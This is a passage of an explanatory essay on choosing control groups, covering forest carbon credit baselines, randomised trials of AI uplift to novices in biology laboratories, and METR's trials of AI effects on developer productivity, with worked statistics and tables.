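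Swinfield and colleagues also tried to measure how much each step contributed. Across the 17 projects, developers claimed to have prevented the loss of a median of 0.95% of a project's forest a year, compared with 0.18% in the independent estimates. Replacing the independent control areas with the developers' reference areas accounted for 57% of the gap.

How much of the rest comes from forecasting is less certain. The developers' own satellite maps showed less forest loss inside the projects than the independent data did. If the maps also missed some loss in the reference areas, the forecasting models must have added more loss to make up the difference, and would account for about 78% of the gap. Without an adjustment for this missed loss, their share is about 40%. The adjustment is a guess because developers did not report forest loss in their reference areas. The sample was also small,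 and most of the individual effects were not statistically significant. The choice of area and the forecast both seem to matter, but the exact split between them is unreliable.

### Were the satellite data good enough?

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for the 2023 study to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them work for Space Intelligence, which supplies data on such projects, and one is an unpaid member of a Verra advisory group, but their arguments are specific enough to check.

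The first concerns Global Forest Change, the worldwide satellite map that the study used. The map's own website warns against estimating areas by counting its pixels, which is what West and colleagues did. Suppose the map detects a share $R_d$ of real clearing and wrongly marks a share $R_f$ of standing forest as cleared. If two sites of equal size really lost $D_1$ and $D_2$ hectares, the difference on the map will be

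$$(D_1 - D_2)(R_d - R_f)$$

In wet tropical forest, the map's makers put $R_d$ at 0.83 and $R_f$ at 0.002, so the map understates a project's effect by about 17%. In the drier woodlands of southern and eastern Africa, earlier research that Mitchard co-authored implies values of 0.19 and 0.08. At those rates, the map would understate the effect by 89%. The map also became more sensitive after 2012, so two forests that looked alike before a project might look different on it afterwards even if nothing had changed on the ground.

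An error of 17% could explain little of the tenfold overclaiming, but an error of 89% could explain nearly all of it. The 2025 *Science* study can't settle whether map error was the cause, because it used the same map. Swinfield and colleagues ran a better test using a different map, the European Union's annual record of change in moist tropical forests. Across 36 project areas, it showed a median forest loss of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% in the developers' own reports. With a narrower definition of deforestation, the two sources did not differ significantly. Under either definition, the independent data did not omit clearing that the developers had reported. Evaluations based on this map also found overcrediting.

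That answers the objection well for wet forests. But the EU map covers only the humid tropics, so it provides little evidence about dry woodland in Tanzania and Zambia, where the objection is strongest. The 2023 findings for individual projects there remain doubtful.

### Were the control areas comparable?

Mitchard and colleagues are also persuasive about some of the matches. One project in the Democratic Republic of Congo protects dense rainforest inside a logging concession. Three of its four control areas were in savanna woodland, the fourth was more than 600 kilometres away, and none was in a logging concession. The 2023 study did not match on distance from roads, which a review of the research had identified as the most important driver of deforestation. (The Brazilian study did include it, and used a different satellite map.)

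Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) adds that each project was compared with between one and nine circular control areas, often hundreds of kilometres away. It also argues that the method selects forests under little threat. A project area must be fully forested on its start date, so it has little past clearing to match, and the best statistical match may be a forest that nobody wants to clear. West and colleagues foresaw this problem, so they matched on clearing in the surrounding 10 kilometres. But Mitchard and colleagues found that in over 80% of cases the controls' surroundings had still lost less forest than the projects' surroundings, which would make the projects look less effective than they were.

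The rebuttal's best-known finding is that 24 of 30 control sets failed at least one of two common tests. The original backtest allowed the control to miss by up to 0.5% of the project's total area, which is very lenient for a project that had lost less than 0.5% of its forest. Mitchard and colleagues instead required the largest miss to be less than 20% of the project's own forest loss, and the error in the second half of the backtest to be less than five times the error in the first. They chose the 20% limit partly because it seemed to keep only the matches that looked good by eye.

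A project in Tanzania had lost only about 7 hectares of forest by the end of the backtest, and its synthetic control was off by about 261 hectares. The control passed the original test but failed the stricter one by a wide margin. The developer's baseline forecast about 11,400 hectares of clearing, so the control's error was only about 2% of the baseline. The stricter test is the right one for deciding whether a small project effect is real, but it is less useful for deciding whether a baseline is far too high.

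The results were also sensitive to the method. When Mitchard and colleagues removed the filter for clearing in the surroundings, seven projects switched between having more and less deforestation than their controls. West and colleagues had good reasons for using the filter, so this test partly compares their method with a worse one. Still, the switches are a reason not to rely on the 2023 estimate for any single project.

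The critics suggested matching small plots of land instead of whole projects. Some researchers had already done this, and more have since. An earlier evaluation that Mitchard and colleagues cite as an example found forest loss of 0.2% a year in projects and 0.4% in matched plots. The reduction was significant but far smaller than the projects had claimed. In the 17 projects that Swinfield and colleagues examined, the matched plots, unlike the developers' reference areas, were nearly identical to the project land on every measured feature.

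### Calculation errors and researchers' choices

West and colleagues compared the reductions they found with the credits that developers had forecast, not the smaller number that Verra had issued. Their baselines also included clearing from before the projects began, which made each hectare saved seem worth fewer credits. Correcting both errors raises the share of good credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, according to Mitchard and colleagues. That is a large relative increase, but about nine in ten credits remain unsupported.

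Verra objects more generally that researchers who build synthetic controls have to choose the donor pool, the variables and the cut-offs, and could pick whichever combination gives the result they want. Critics complain when developers use the same freedom. Verra also points out that the 2023 study covered only about a quarter of its registered projects.

The sample is now much larger, and six evaluations with different designs have all found overcrediting, though they are not fully independent. West co-wrote two of them and the 2026 synthesis, which addresses several of these objections. Some of the synthesis's other authors helped found, or are trustees of, an initiative to bring scientific methods into credit markets, and members of the team developed the method used in one of the six evaluations.

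All six studies could also have missed the same hidden difference between projects and controls, such as the value of the land to farmers. One of them found that, to explain its result, such a difference would need to affect deforestation several times as strongly as the most influential factor the researchers had measured. A hidden factor is therefore unlikely to explain a tenfold gap, but it could easily change the result for a project that appears to have saved a few hundred hectares.

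The larger studies cast doubt on one of West and colleagues' conclusions. In the preprint of their 2023 study, they said that most projects had not reduced deforestation, but a result that isn't statistically significant may simply reflect a small sample. The combined estimates point to a reduction in 36 of 44 projects. Julia Jones, a co-author of the synthesis, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "'bad credits' do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'".

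### Taking the baseline away from developers

Verra has begun to replace the old methodologies with VM0048, under which developers no longer choose a reference area. A data provider with no direct stake in the number of credits measures average forest loss across a jurisdiction over five or six years, and that average becomes the forecast. Projects inside the jurisdiction can then receive baselines based on a map of where clearing is most likely.

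Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement because it removes the conflict of interest and a major source of bias. The shorter history also helps. In the invented region where clearing fell from 1,000 hectares to 500, the average of the last five years is 700 hectares rather than 850, though that is still 200 too high if clearing stays at 500. In jurisdictions without any programme, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%.

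These errors might cancel out if jurisdictions joined at random, but a government is more likely to join when it expects clearing to fall, perhaps because it has just passed a new forest law. Expecting to join could even encourage more clearing beforehand, which would raise the average. The risk maps are another weak point because they are part of the modelling that seems to have inflated the old baselines.

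Revising baselines more often would limit how long an error lasts. After the Brazilian study, West and colleagues argued that ten years between revisions was too long. A more thorough remedy is to issue credits only after comparing each project with control areas over the same years. Verra already has methodologies of this kind for planting trees and for managing timber forests better. Developers of projects to prevent deforestation would face less predictable income, but they would not wait longer for their credits, because they must already measure forest loss before claiming any.

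Once money depended on control areas, someone could deliberately degrade one to make a project look better, West and colleagues warn. They also warn that a long project may outlast the comparable forest around it. Drawing many small control plots from a wide region and keeping their locations secret would make deliberate degradation less likely.

Accurate baselines would also make credits more expensive. If a typical project's results justify about a quarter of the credits it sells, it would have to charge roughly four times as much per credit to pay the same rangers.

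## Biology trials with an internet-only control group

Researchers who test whether AI could help someone misuse biology can create a comparison group in advance by randomly assigning participants, whereas forest researchers have to find a comparison for a project that already exists. The biology researchers usually give one group AI models plus the internet and the control group the internet alone. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, but it doesn't establish whether the internet alone is the right baseline.

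Trained biologists can already do much of what an attacker would need to do, so the trials mostly test whether AI could bring an untrained person closer to that level. The control group gets internet access because such a person can already read papers and watch videos online. If the control group had no help at all, the measured effect of AI would include gains that participants could have made with a search engine.

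The research institute RAND and the AI developer OpenAI both published trials of this kind in 2024, in which participants planned attacks or answered questions in writing. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Biologists with access to AI scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those with only the internet, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher. Neither organisation found a statistically significant effect. The trials are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models tested and because a good written plan is weak evidence that its author could carry it out.

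### What the control group goes without

An internet-only control group usually has no expert to ask. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial so far. To simulate a novice working alone, the researchers blocked email and messaging apps and let participants read discussion forums but not post on them. A real attacker might have a friend with laboratory training, in which case AI would probably help the attacker less. In a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) instead offered a specialist's help to anyone in either group who got stuck.

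The control group also has no earlier AI models. By 2025 anyone could use a capable chatbot, so a developer deciding whether to release a new one may want to know what it adds to those already available. An internet-only trial can't tell the developer that, because the measured effect includes whatever last year's model would have done. (Developers' safety frameworks differ on whether to use such a pre-AI baseline or a post-AI one.)

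Google now puts AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. A control participant who reads one has used something like the product under test, which trial designers call contamination. Hong and colleagues blocked these answers with firewalls on the network and on each device. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had control participants search through Google's "Web" tab, which omits AI Overviews.

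Suppose that 5% of novices complete a task with an AI-free internet, 10% with a search engine that includes AI answers, and 20% with a full chatbot. If a trial blocks the AI answers in the control group, the measured effect is fourfold, which is what AI adds in total. If it allows them, the effect is twofold, which is what a chatbot adds to searching as most people now do it. Both results are accurate, but a researcher who intends the first comparison and gets the second by accident will underestimate the AI's risk.

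### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues ran their trial for Active Site, a research nonprofit, between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it.

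The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All participants took a four-hour course on using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The trial had five tasks, all using low-risk materials. Three of them, cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, were a core sequence representing the steps of building a virus from its genetic code. Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three as their main outcome before the trial began. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling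 the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters.

The individual tasks look slightly better for AI, as a summary of the trial, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, shows:

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |

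None of these differences is statistically significant, although the one for cell culture comes close (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet-only group reached each step except the last one in molecular cloning.

So few people finished the core sequence that Hong and colleagues added a statistical model that combines all five tasks and allows for some participants being better at everything. The model estimates a 1.42-fold effect of AI on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32-fold (0.69 to 2.35), even though slightly fewer people in the AI group completed it. This estimate can be above 1 because the model also uses data from tasks such as cell culture,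 where many more people succeeded.

That is reasonable if AI helps about equally with different kinds of laboratory work, but it may not. In molecular cloning, the chatbots often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. The team also decided on the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the 1.4-fold figure is weaker evidence than the main result would have been if more people had succeeded. It still gives a fair idea of which effect sizes are consistent with the data. A modest improvement on a typical task is likely but unproven, and a fivefold improvement is very unlikely.

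The trial was too small to show much more. Given the control group's 6.6% success rate, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%. Even for a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

Contamination of the control group seems to have been minor. In a survey at the end, 65 control participants said they had never used AI during the study, two had used it once, and two had used it in up to a quarter of sessions. The other seven gave no answer, mostly because they had dropped out or lost touch. Some participants may have lied. Leaving out the four who admitted using AI did not change any conclusion. Even if those four and the seven who gave no answer had all received the full benefit of AI, the true effect on cell culture would be about 16 percentage points instead of 14.

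Participants also knew which group they were in. People who think they are in the worse group may try less hard, which would make AI seem more helpful than it is. There is little sign that this happened. In each group, 64 people attended at least 35 sessions, and both groups reported similar effort and frustration. But over the eight weeks, the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

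### Forecasts for both groups

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions for the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had made their own assumptions when deciding how many people to recruit.

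| | Internet only | With AI | Implied multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Hong and colleagues, planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Forecasters expected too much both of AI and of novices working without it, and the two errors are hard to separate. The median forecast for the AI group was 22 percentage points too high. If forecasters believed AI would multiply success by 2.25 (27 divided by 12), knowing the true control rate would have led them to predict about 15%, removing 12 points of the error. If they believed AI would add 15 points, they would have predicted about 22%, removing only five.

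The virologists' forecasts of both rates were the least accurate by a wide margin. Yet the multiple their forecasts imply is the closest of the four to the pooled estimate of 1.32. They seem to have badly misjudged how hard their own work is for beginners while being roughly right about how much AI would help. I would not rely heavily on this if other evidence were available, because there were only 17 virologists and the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

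The research team made a similar mistake. Based on pilot work, they expected 53% of the control group to succeed at cell culture, which was almost exactly right. They also expected 58.5% to succeed at molecular cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. This is why a trial designed to have a 90% chance of detecting the expected effect had so few successes to compare.

The control group's result is therefore a finding in its own right. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do in a laboratory. Someone who thought that 30% of novices could complete the core tasks with the internet alone had reason to worry before chatbots existed. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused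 outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

### Larger effects on paper

Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects in a study done entirely on computers. Novices answered difficult biology questions and completed coding tasks from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. In the main result, they were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

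That figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in one group with successes per failure in the other. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4-fold. The odds ratio is only modestly higher than this because both success rates are low. If the control group had answered half the questions correctly, the same odds ratio would have meant a rise to 81%, or only 1.6-fold.

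Ten people without science backgrounds answered all the short questions, alternating between working with and without AI. This prevents differences in ability between groups from distorting the result. But someone who learns from a chatbot may later do better without one, which would violate Holland's assumption of causal transience and make the effect of AI look too small. The other 47 participants, who had science or engineering backgrounds, were each assigned to one condition, and most completed a single coding task.

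The Los Alamos pilot had ten participants, five in each group, who had to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without succeeded, a threefold difference. Within two attempts, four with AI and three without had succeeded, a 1.3-fold difference. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without, a 1.5-fold difference. If the one control participant who succeeded on the first attempt had failed, the first multiple would have been infinite. The groups were too small for any of these multiples to be a usable estimate, and Romero-Severson and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

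Anthropic has run trials before releasing some of its models. According to Zhang and colleagues, its tests of Claude 4 showed notable uplift for novices planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Later trials involved people with doctorates. In its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported a 1.97-fold improvement over the internet alone on a written task about reconstructing a virus. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), it reported that average scores rose 1.7-fold, from 0.37 to 0.64, although graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

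### Why the multiples differ

| Trial and outcome | Internet only | With AI | Multiple | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 23 |
| Zhang and colleagues, pathogen questions | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 31 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, first attempt | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 40 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 37% | 64% | 1.7 | 27 |
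| Romero-Severson and colleagues, two attempts | 60% | 80% | 1.3 | 20 |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.2 | 14 |
| Zhang and colleagues, long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −5 |
| Hong and colleagues, core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1 |

The trials used different AI models, but that can't be the main reason for the spread, because the multiples also vary widely within single trials.

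A trial's result depends most on the task. A chatbot can answer a written question directly. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so some participants would have done better to copy the model's answer. In cell culture, participants have to do the work themselves. They have to notice by eye when cells are dying, and a video may teach that better than text.

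Researchers also influence the multiple by choosing how hard to make the task. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that very few people in the control group should be able to finish a good task, since otherwise there is no room for AI to help. They suggest limiting time or mislabelling samples to make a task harder. This is sensible if the aim is to detect whether AI helps at all, but it also favours large multiples, because a low control rate makes them possible. A reader who sees only the multiple won't know that the designers chose a task few controls could finish. The Active Site trial illustrates the risk of making a task too hard, since a task that almost nobody finishes even with AI is as uninformative as one that everybody finishes.

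The multiple also depends on who takes part, partly because people with doctorates start from a higher score, so even a large gain in points gives a small multiple. The lower multiples in Anthropic's later trials therefore don't show that experts gain less from AI. The experts gained an average of 27 points, more than novices gained on virology questions in Zhang and colleagues' study, although the tasks and scoring are too different for a strict comparison.

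The materials given to a control group can eliminate the measured effect of AI. On the long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper, and AI made no significant difference. They suspect that with the paper in hand, participants mainly had to read rather than search for information. But the participants' instructions accidentally omitted a section and some models refused to help, which could also explain the result. If one well-chosen paper can provide most of the help that AI would have, then part of AI's benefit to novices is finding the right source.

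Replacing the novices' control score with an expert's has a similar effect. Experts without AI scored 22.2% on the virology questions and 31% on the pathogen questions. Novices with AI scored 1.2 and 1.3 times as high as these experts, compared with 5.4 and 4.0 times as high as the novice control group. The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had at most 30. But it fits an attacker who could recruit an expert better than the usual comparison does.

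### Thresholds stated as multiples

A developer might promise to add safeguards once a model makes novices several times more likely to succeed. The same percentage-point rise can meet that threshold on one task and miss it on another, even though the rule seems to apply to any task. Righetti gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter in a future trial. On any task, that would mean 150 more successes for every thousand people who tried. It would take the success rate for the core sequence from 6.6% to 21.6%, which is about 3.3-fold, and the rate for cell culture from 55% to 70%, or about 1.3-fold.

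Some thresholds can't be reached when the control group does well. If 55% of the control group succeeds at cell culture, an AI that brought everyone to 100% would have a multiple of 1.8, so no model could cross a fivefold threshold on that task.

When the control group's success rate is low, a small change in the number of control successes changes the multiple a lot. Suppose a repeat of the Active Site trial found 20 successes among 77 people with AI, or 26%. With five successes among 76 controls, the multiple would be 3.9. With three it would be 6.6, and with seven it would be 2.8. Chance alone could easily change the number of control successes by two, which could change whether the model is judged to have crossed a fivefold threshold.

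There is a reasonable case for expressing uplift as a multiple. Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so the trial's success rates probably overstate what a novice could do at home. If those obstacles reduced success by the same proportion with and without AI, the ratio would stay the same while the difference in percentage points shrank. But the multiples in the trials range from below one to more than five, depending on the task, so there is little reason to expect any one of them to apply to an attack.

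The meaning of an uplift multiple also depends on how much of the work it covers. If an attack took five independent steps and AI made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all five would become nearly six times as likely. Successes in a laboratory aren't really independent, because the same careful people tend to succeed at everything, and Hong and colleagues' estimate for three tasks together is no higher than for one. Even so, a threshold that doesn't specify whether it applies to one step or the whole sequence could be ambiguous by a large factor.

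Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 5% of the internet group and 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks. Their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled the estimated risk. It makes sense that the risk would rise proportionally less than the success rate, because the outbreaks include laboratory accidents, which have nothing to do with novices. A useful threshold would therefore specify the task, the people and the control condition, and set a minimum success rate with AI alongside any multiple of the control group's rate.

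### Does the control become unrealistic?

The main objection to the internet-only control is that fewer and fewer people look things up without AI. A novice with bad intentions in 2026 would use a chatbot, and would have to make an effort to search without one. On this view, the trials compare a new model with an option that nobody would choose.

How serious this objection is depends on the decision the trial informs. It is strong if a developer uses an internet-only trial to decide whether one more release would add risk, because the measured uplift will include help that older models already provide. This errs on the side of caution, since it makes the release look more dangerous than it is. The objection has little force when a government wants to know whether AI as a whole has made biological attacks easier, because that requires a comparison with a world without AI, even though such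 conditions are now rare.

Defenders of the control reply that it keeps results comparable across trials. Active Site describes its 2025 results as a baseline for later trials. Righetti would like such trials about twice a year, so that researchers can check their quicker benchmark tests against them. Comparing each new model only with the previous one would bring back the "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases add up unnoticed.

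But the reply assumes that the control stays the same, which blocking chatbots doesn't guarantee. Participants can still find AI-written text on ordinary websites and forums. The participants also change over time. Students who have used AI throughout their studies may be worse at searching without it, which would make later AI models look better. They may also have learned more biology from it beforehand, which would make later models look worse.

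Researchers could check for such changes by comparing the control group's success rate across trials, but the Active Site trial was too small to provide a precise starting point. Five of its 76 controls succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, so the rate could double without anyone being able to tell. Cell culture, where 42 of the 76 controls succeeded, would be a better task for tracking changes, although it measures the danger less directly.

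A third group using an older AI model would help more. If 7% of participants succeeded with the internet alone, 15% with the older model and 20% with a new one, the trial would show that AI had added 13 points, five of them from the new model. Righetti writes that most of the cost of a trial is fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. But each extra group would need about as many people as the others, and more if the researchers hoped to detect a difference as small as five points. The developer would also have to keep the older model available.

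An internet-only group is still feasible in a biology laboratory. Participants are paid by the hour, they work on borrowed devices, and hardly any depend on AI for tasks they have never tried. Software developers already depend on AI, and many refuse to join a study that might assign them to work without it.

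## Developer productivity when few will work without AI

In early 2025, researchers could still find experienced programmers who would do half their work without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with such programmers between February and June of that year. METR found that AI made the programmers slower, although they thought it had made them faster. In a follow-up later that year, so many developers avoided working without AI that METR did not trust the result.

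### The early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

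Earlier field studies counted outputs such as lines of code, which AI can increase without getting more work done, for instance by writing wordier code. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks before random assignment, then measuring how long each one took.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw gap in average times was 34%, but the researchers adjusted for task difficulty because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

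The 19% figure measures the effect of allowing developers to use AI, whether or not they used it. In the labelled screen recordings, developers used no AI in 16% of the tasks that allowed it. The control condition also permitted search engines, some of which use AI. But the researchers found only three cases of cheating in 54 recordings, so contamination was probably minor.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a cut of 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with AI, later believed they had needed 80, and on average needed 119. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%.

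The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59). But they did each task only once, so they had to guess how long it would have taken under the other condition, which is Holland's missing outcome. Many hours of using the tools barely improved those guesses.

The slowdown may not apply elsewhere. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew them extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute. Becker and colleagues also noted that people who relied heavily on AI might have been less likely to join the study, a minor caveat in 2025 that became the main problem in the follow-up.

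### The follow-up and its missing developers

METR began the second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
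| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up intervals include zero. METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because participants said so, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further, saying the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", but the estimates alone don't support that much confidence.

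METR considers the data unreliable mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before said they would not do half their work without AI, so the keenest users did not take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut developers' pay to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

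Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers mostly abandon the slow tasks, the ones they finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

Task times were also hard to measure because developers often did something else while an AI agent was running. Suppose a task takes 50 minutes by hand. With an agent it takes an hour, but the developer spends only 20 minutes of that giving instructions and checking the result. The task appears to take 20% longer with AI if she reports the whole hour, but 60% less time if she reports only her 20 minutes.

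### How withheld tasks shrink the average

An invented developer has ten tasks to do, each of which would take her ten hours without AI.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Five that AI doesn't help with | 50 | 50 |
| Three that it helps with a little | 30 | 24 |
| Two that it helps with a lot | 20 | 4 |
| All ten | 100 | 78 |

AI cuts her total time by 22%. If she submits everything except the last two tasks, the trial measures a cut of only 7.5%, from 80 hours to 74. If she also withholds the three tasks that AI helps with a little, the measured effect is zero.

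The random assignment still works perfectly for the tasks she submits. A larger trial would only estimate the 7.5% more precisely. The true reduction is

$$r = (1-s)\,m + s\,w$$

where $m$ is the measured reduction, $s$ is the share of no-AI hours that she withholds, and $w$ is the reduction on the withheld work. In the example this gives 0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 80%, or 22%.

METR knows $m$, which was 4% for the new developers, but not the other two quantities. If these developers withheld a tenth of their work and AI would have halved the time for it, the true reduction was about 9%. If they withheld three-tenths and AI would have cut the time by 80%, the true reduction was about 27%. The formula also leaves out people who never joined the trial, who may have gained more than anyone in it.

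TFD (2026), an outside analyst, tried to estimate the effect of selection from METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD found an overall time saving of 6%, with 12% on tasks for which developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The estimate rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those that gained most, assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect. Half may be too high, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld. But the missing tasks could also have gained more than any that remained. The 20% is a useful illustration, but it can't replace the missing data.

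### What developers report

Surveys can reach people who would never join a trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. An 18% cut in task time, the larger of the two follow-up estimates, would make someone only about 1.2 times as fast.

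Some of the gap may be real, since the survey covered different people using newer tools. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed, on two or more questions, at least tenfold gains in the value of their work. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

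The survey also asked about value separately from speed. METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable AI made people's work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) explains why gains in speed and value could differ even if everyone answered accurately.

Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests (code changes submitted for colleagues to review). Without AI, each document and each pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. The increase in the value of her work is between the two, because the extra pull requests are worth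 something, but she didn't think they were worth an hour each before.

The gap grows when AI makes a task much faster. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones. Under METR's assumed formula, value rises by 124%. Someone who builds an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week can truthfully report an enormous speed-up, even though she wouldn't have built it without AI.

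This ranking assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. The first trial gives reason to doubt that, since its developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect. METR acknowledges that such mistakes could reverse the ranking.

### Counting code before and after

Researchers can use company records to study productivity without asking anyone to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

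This before-and-after comparison attributes everything that changed at the company to AI. Its starting point wasn't free of AI either, because some developers were already using Cursor. He and colleagues therefore made use of the fact that developers adopted AI in different months. They compared the change in each adopter's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The answer depends heavily on how they make that comparison:

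| Comparison | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Whole company, early 2025 and April 2026 | 2.09× |
| Each developer before and after adoption, at April 2026 usage | 1.72× |
| The same, with controls for each calendar month | 1.46× |
| Average effect since adoption, with controls for each calendar month | 1.22× |
| Average effect, compared only with developers who had not yet adopted | 1.14× or 1.18×, depending on the method |

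The first three rows describe April 2026, while the last two average over the whole period since adoption, when developers had often used the tools for only a few months. This difference explains some of the drop. The two estimates in the last row are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

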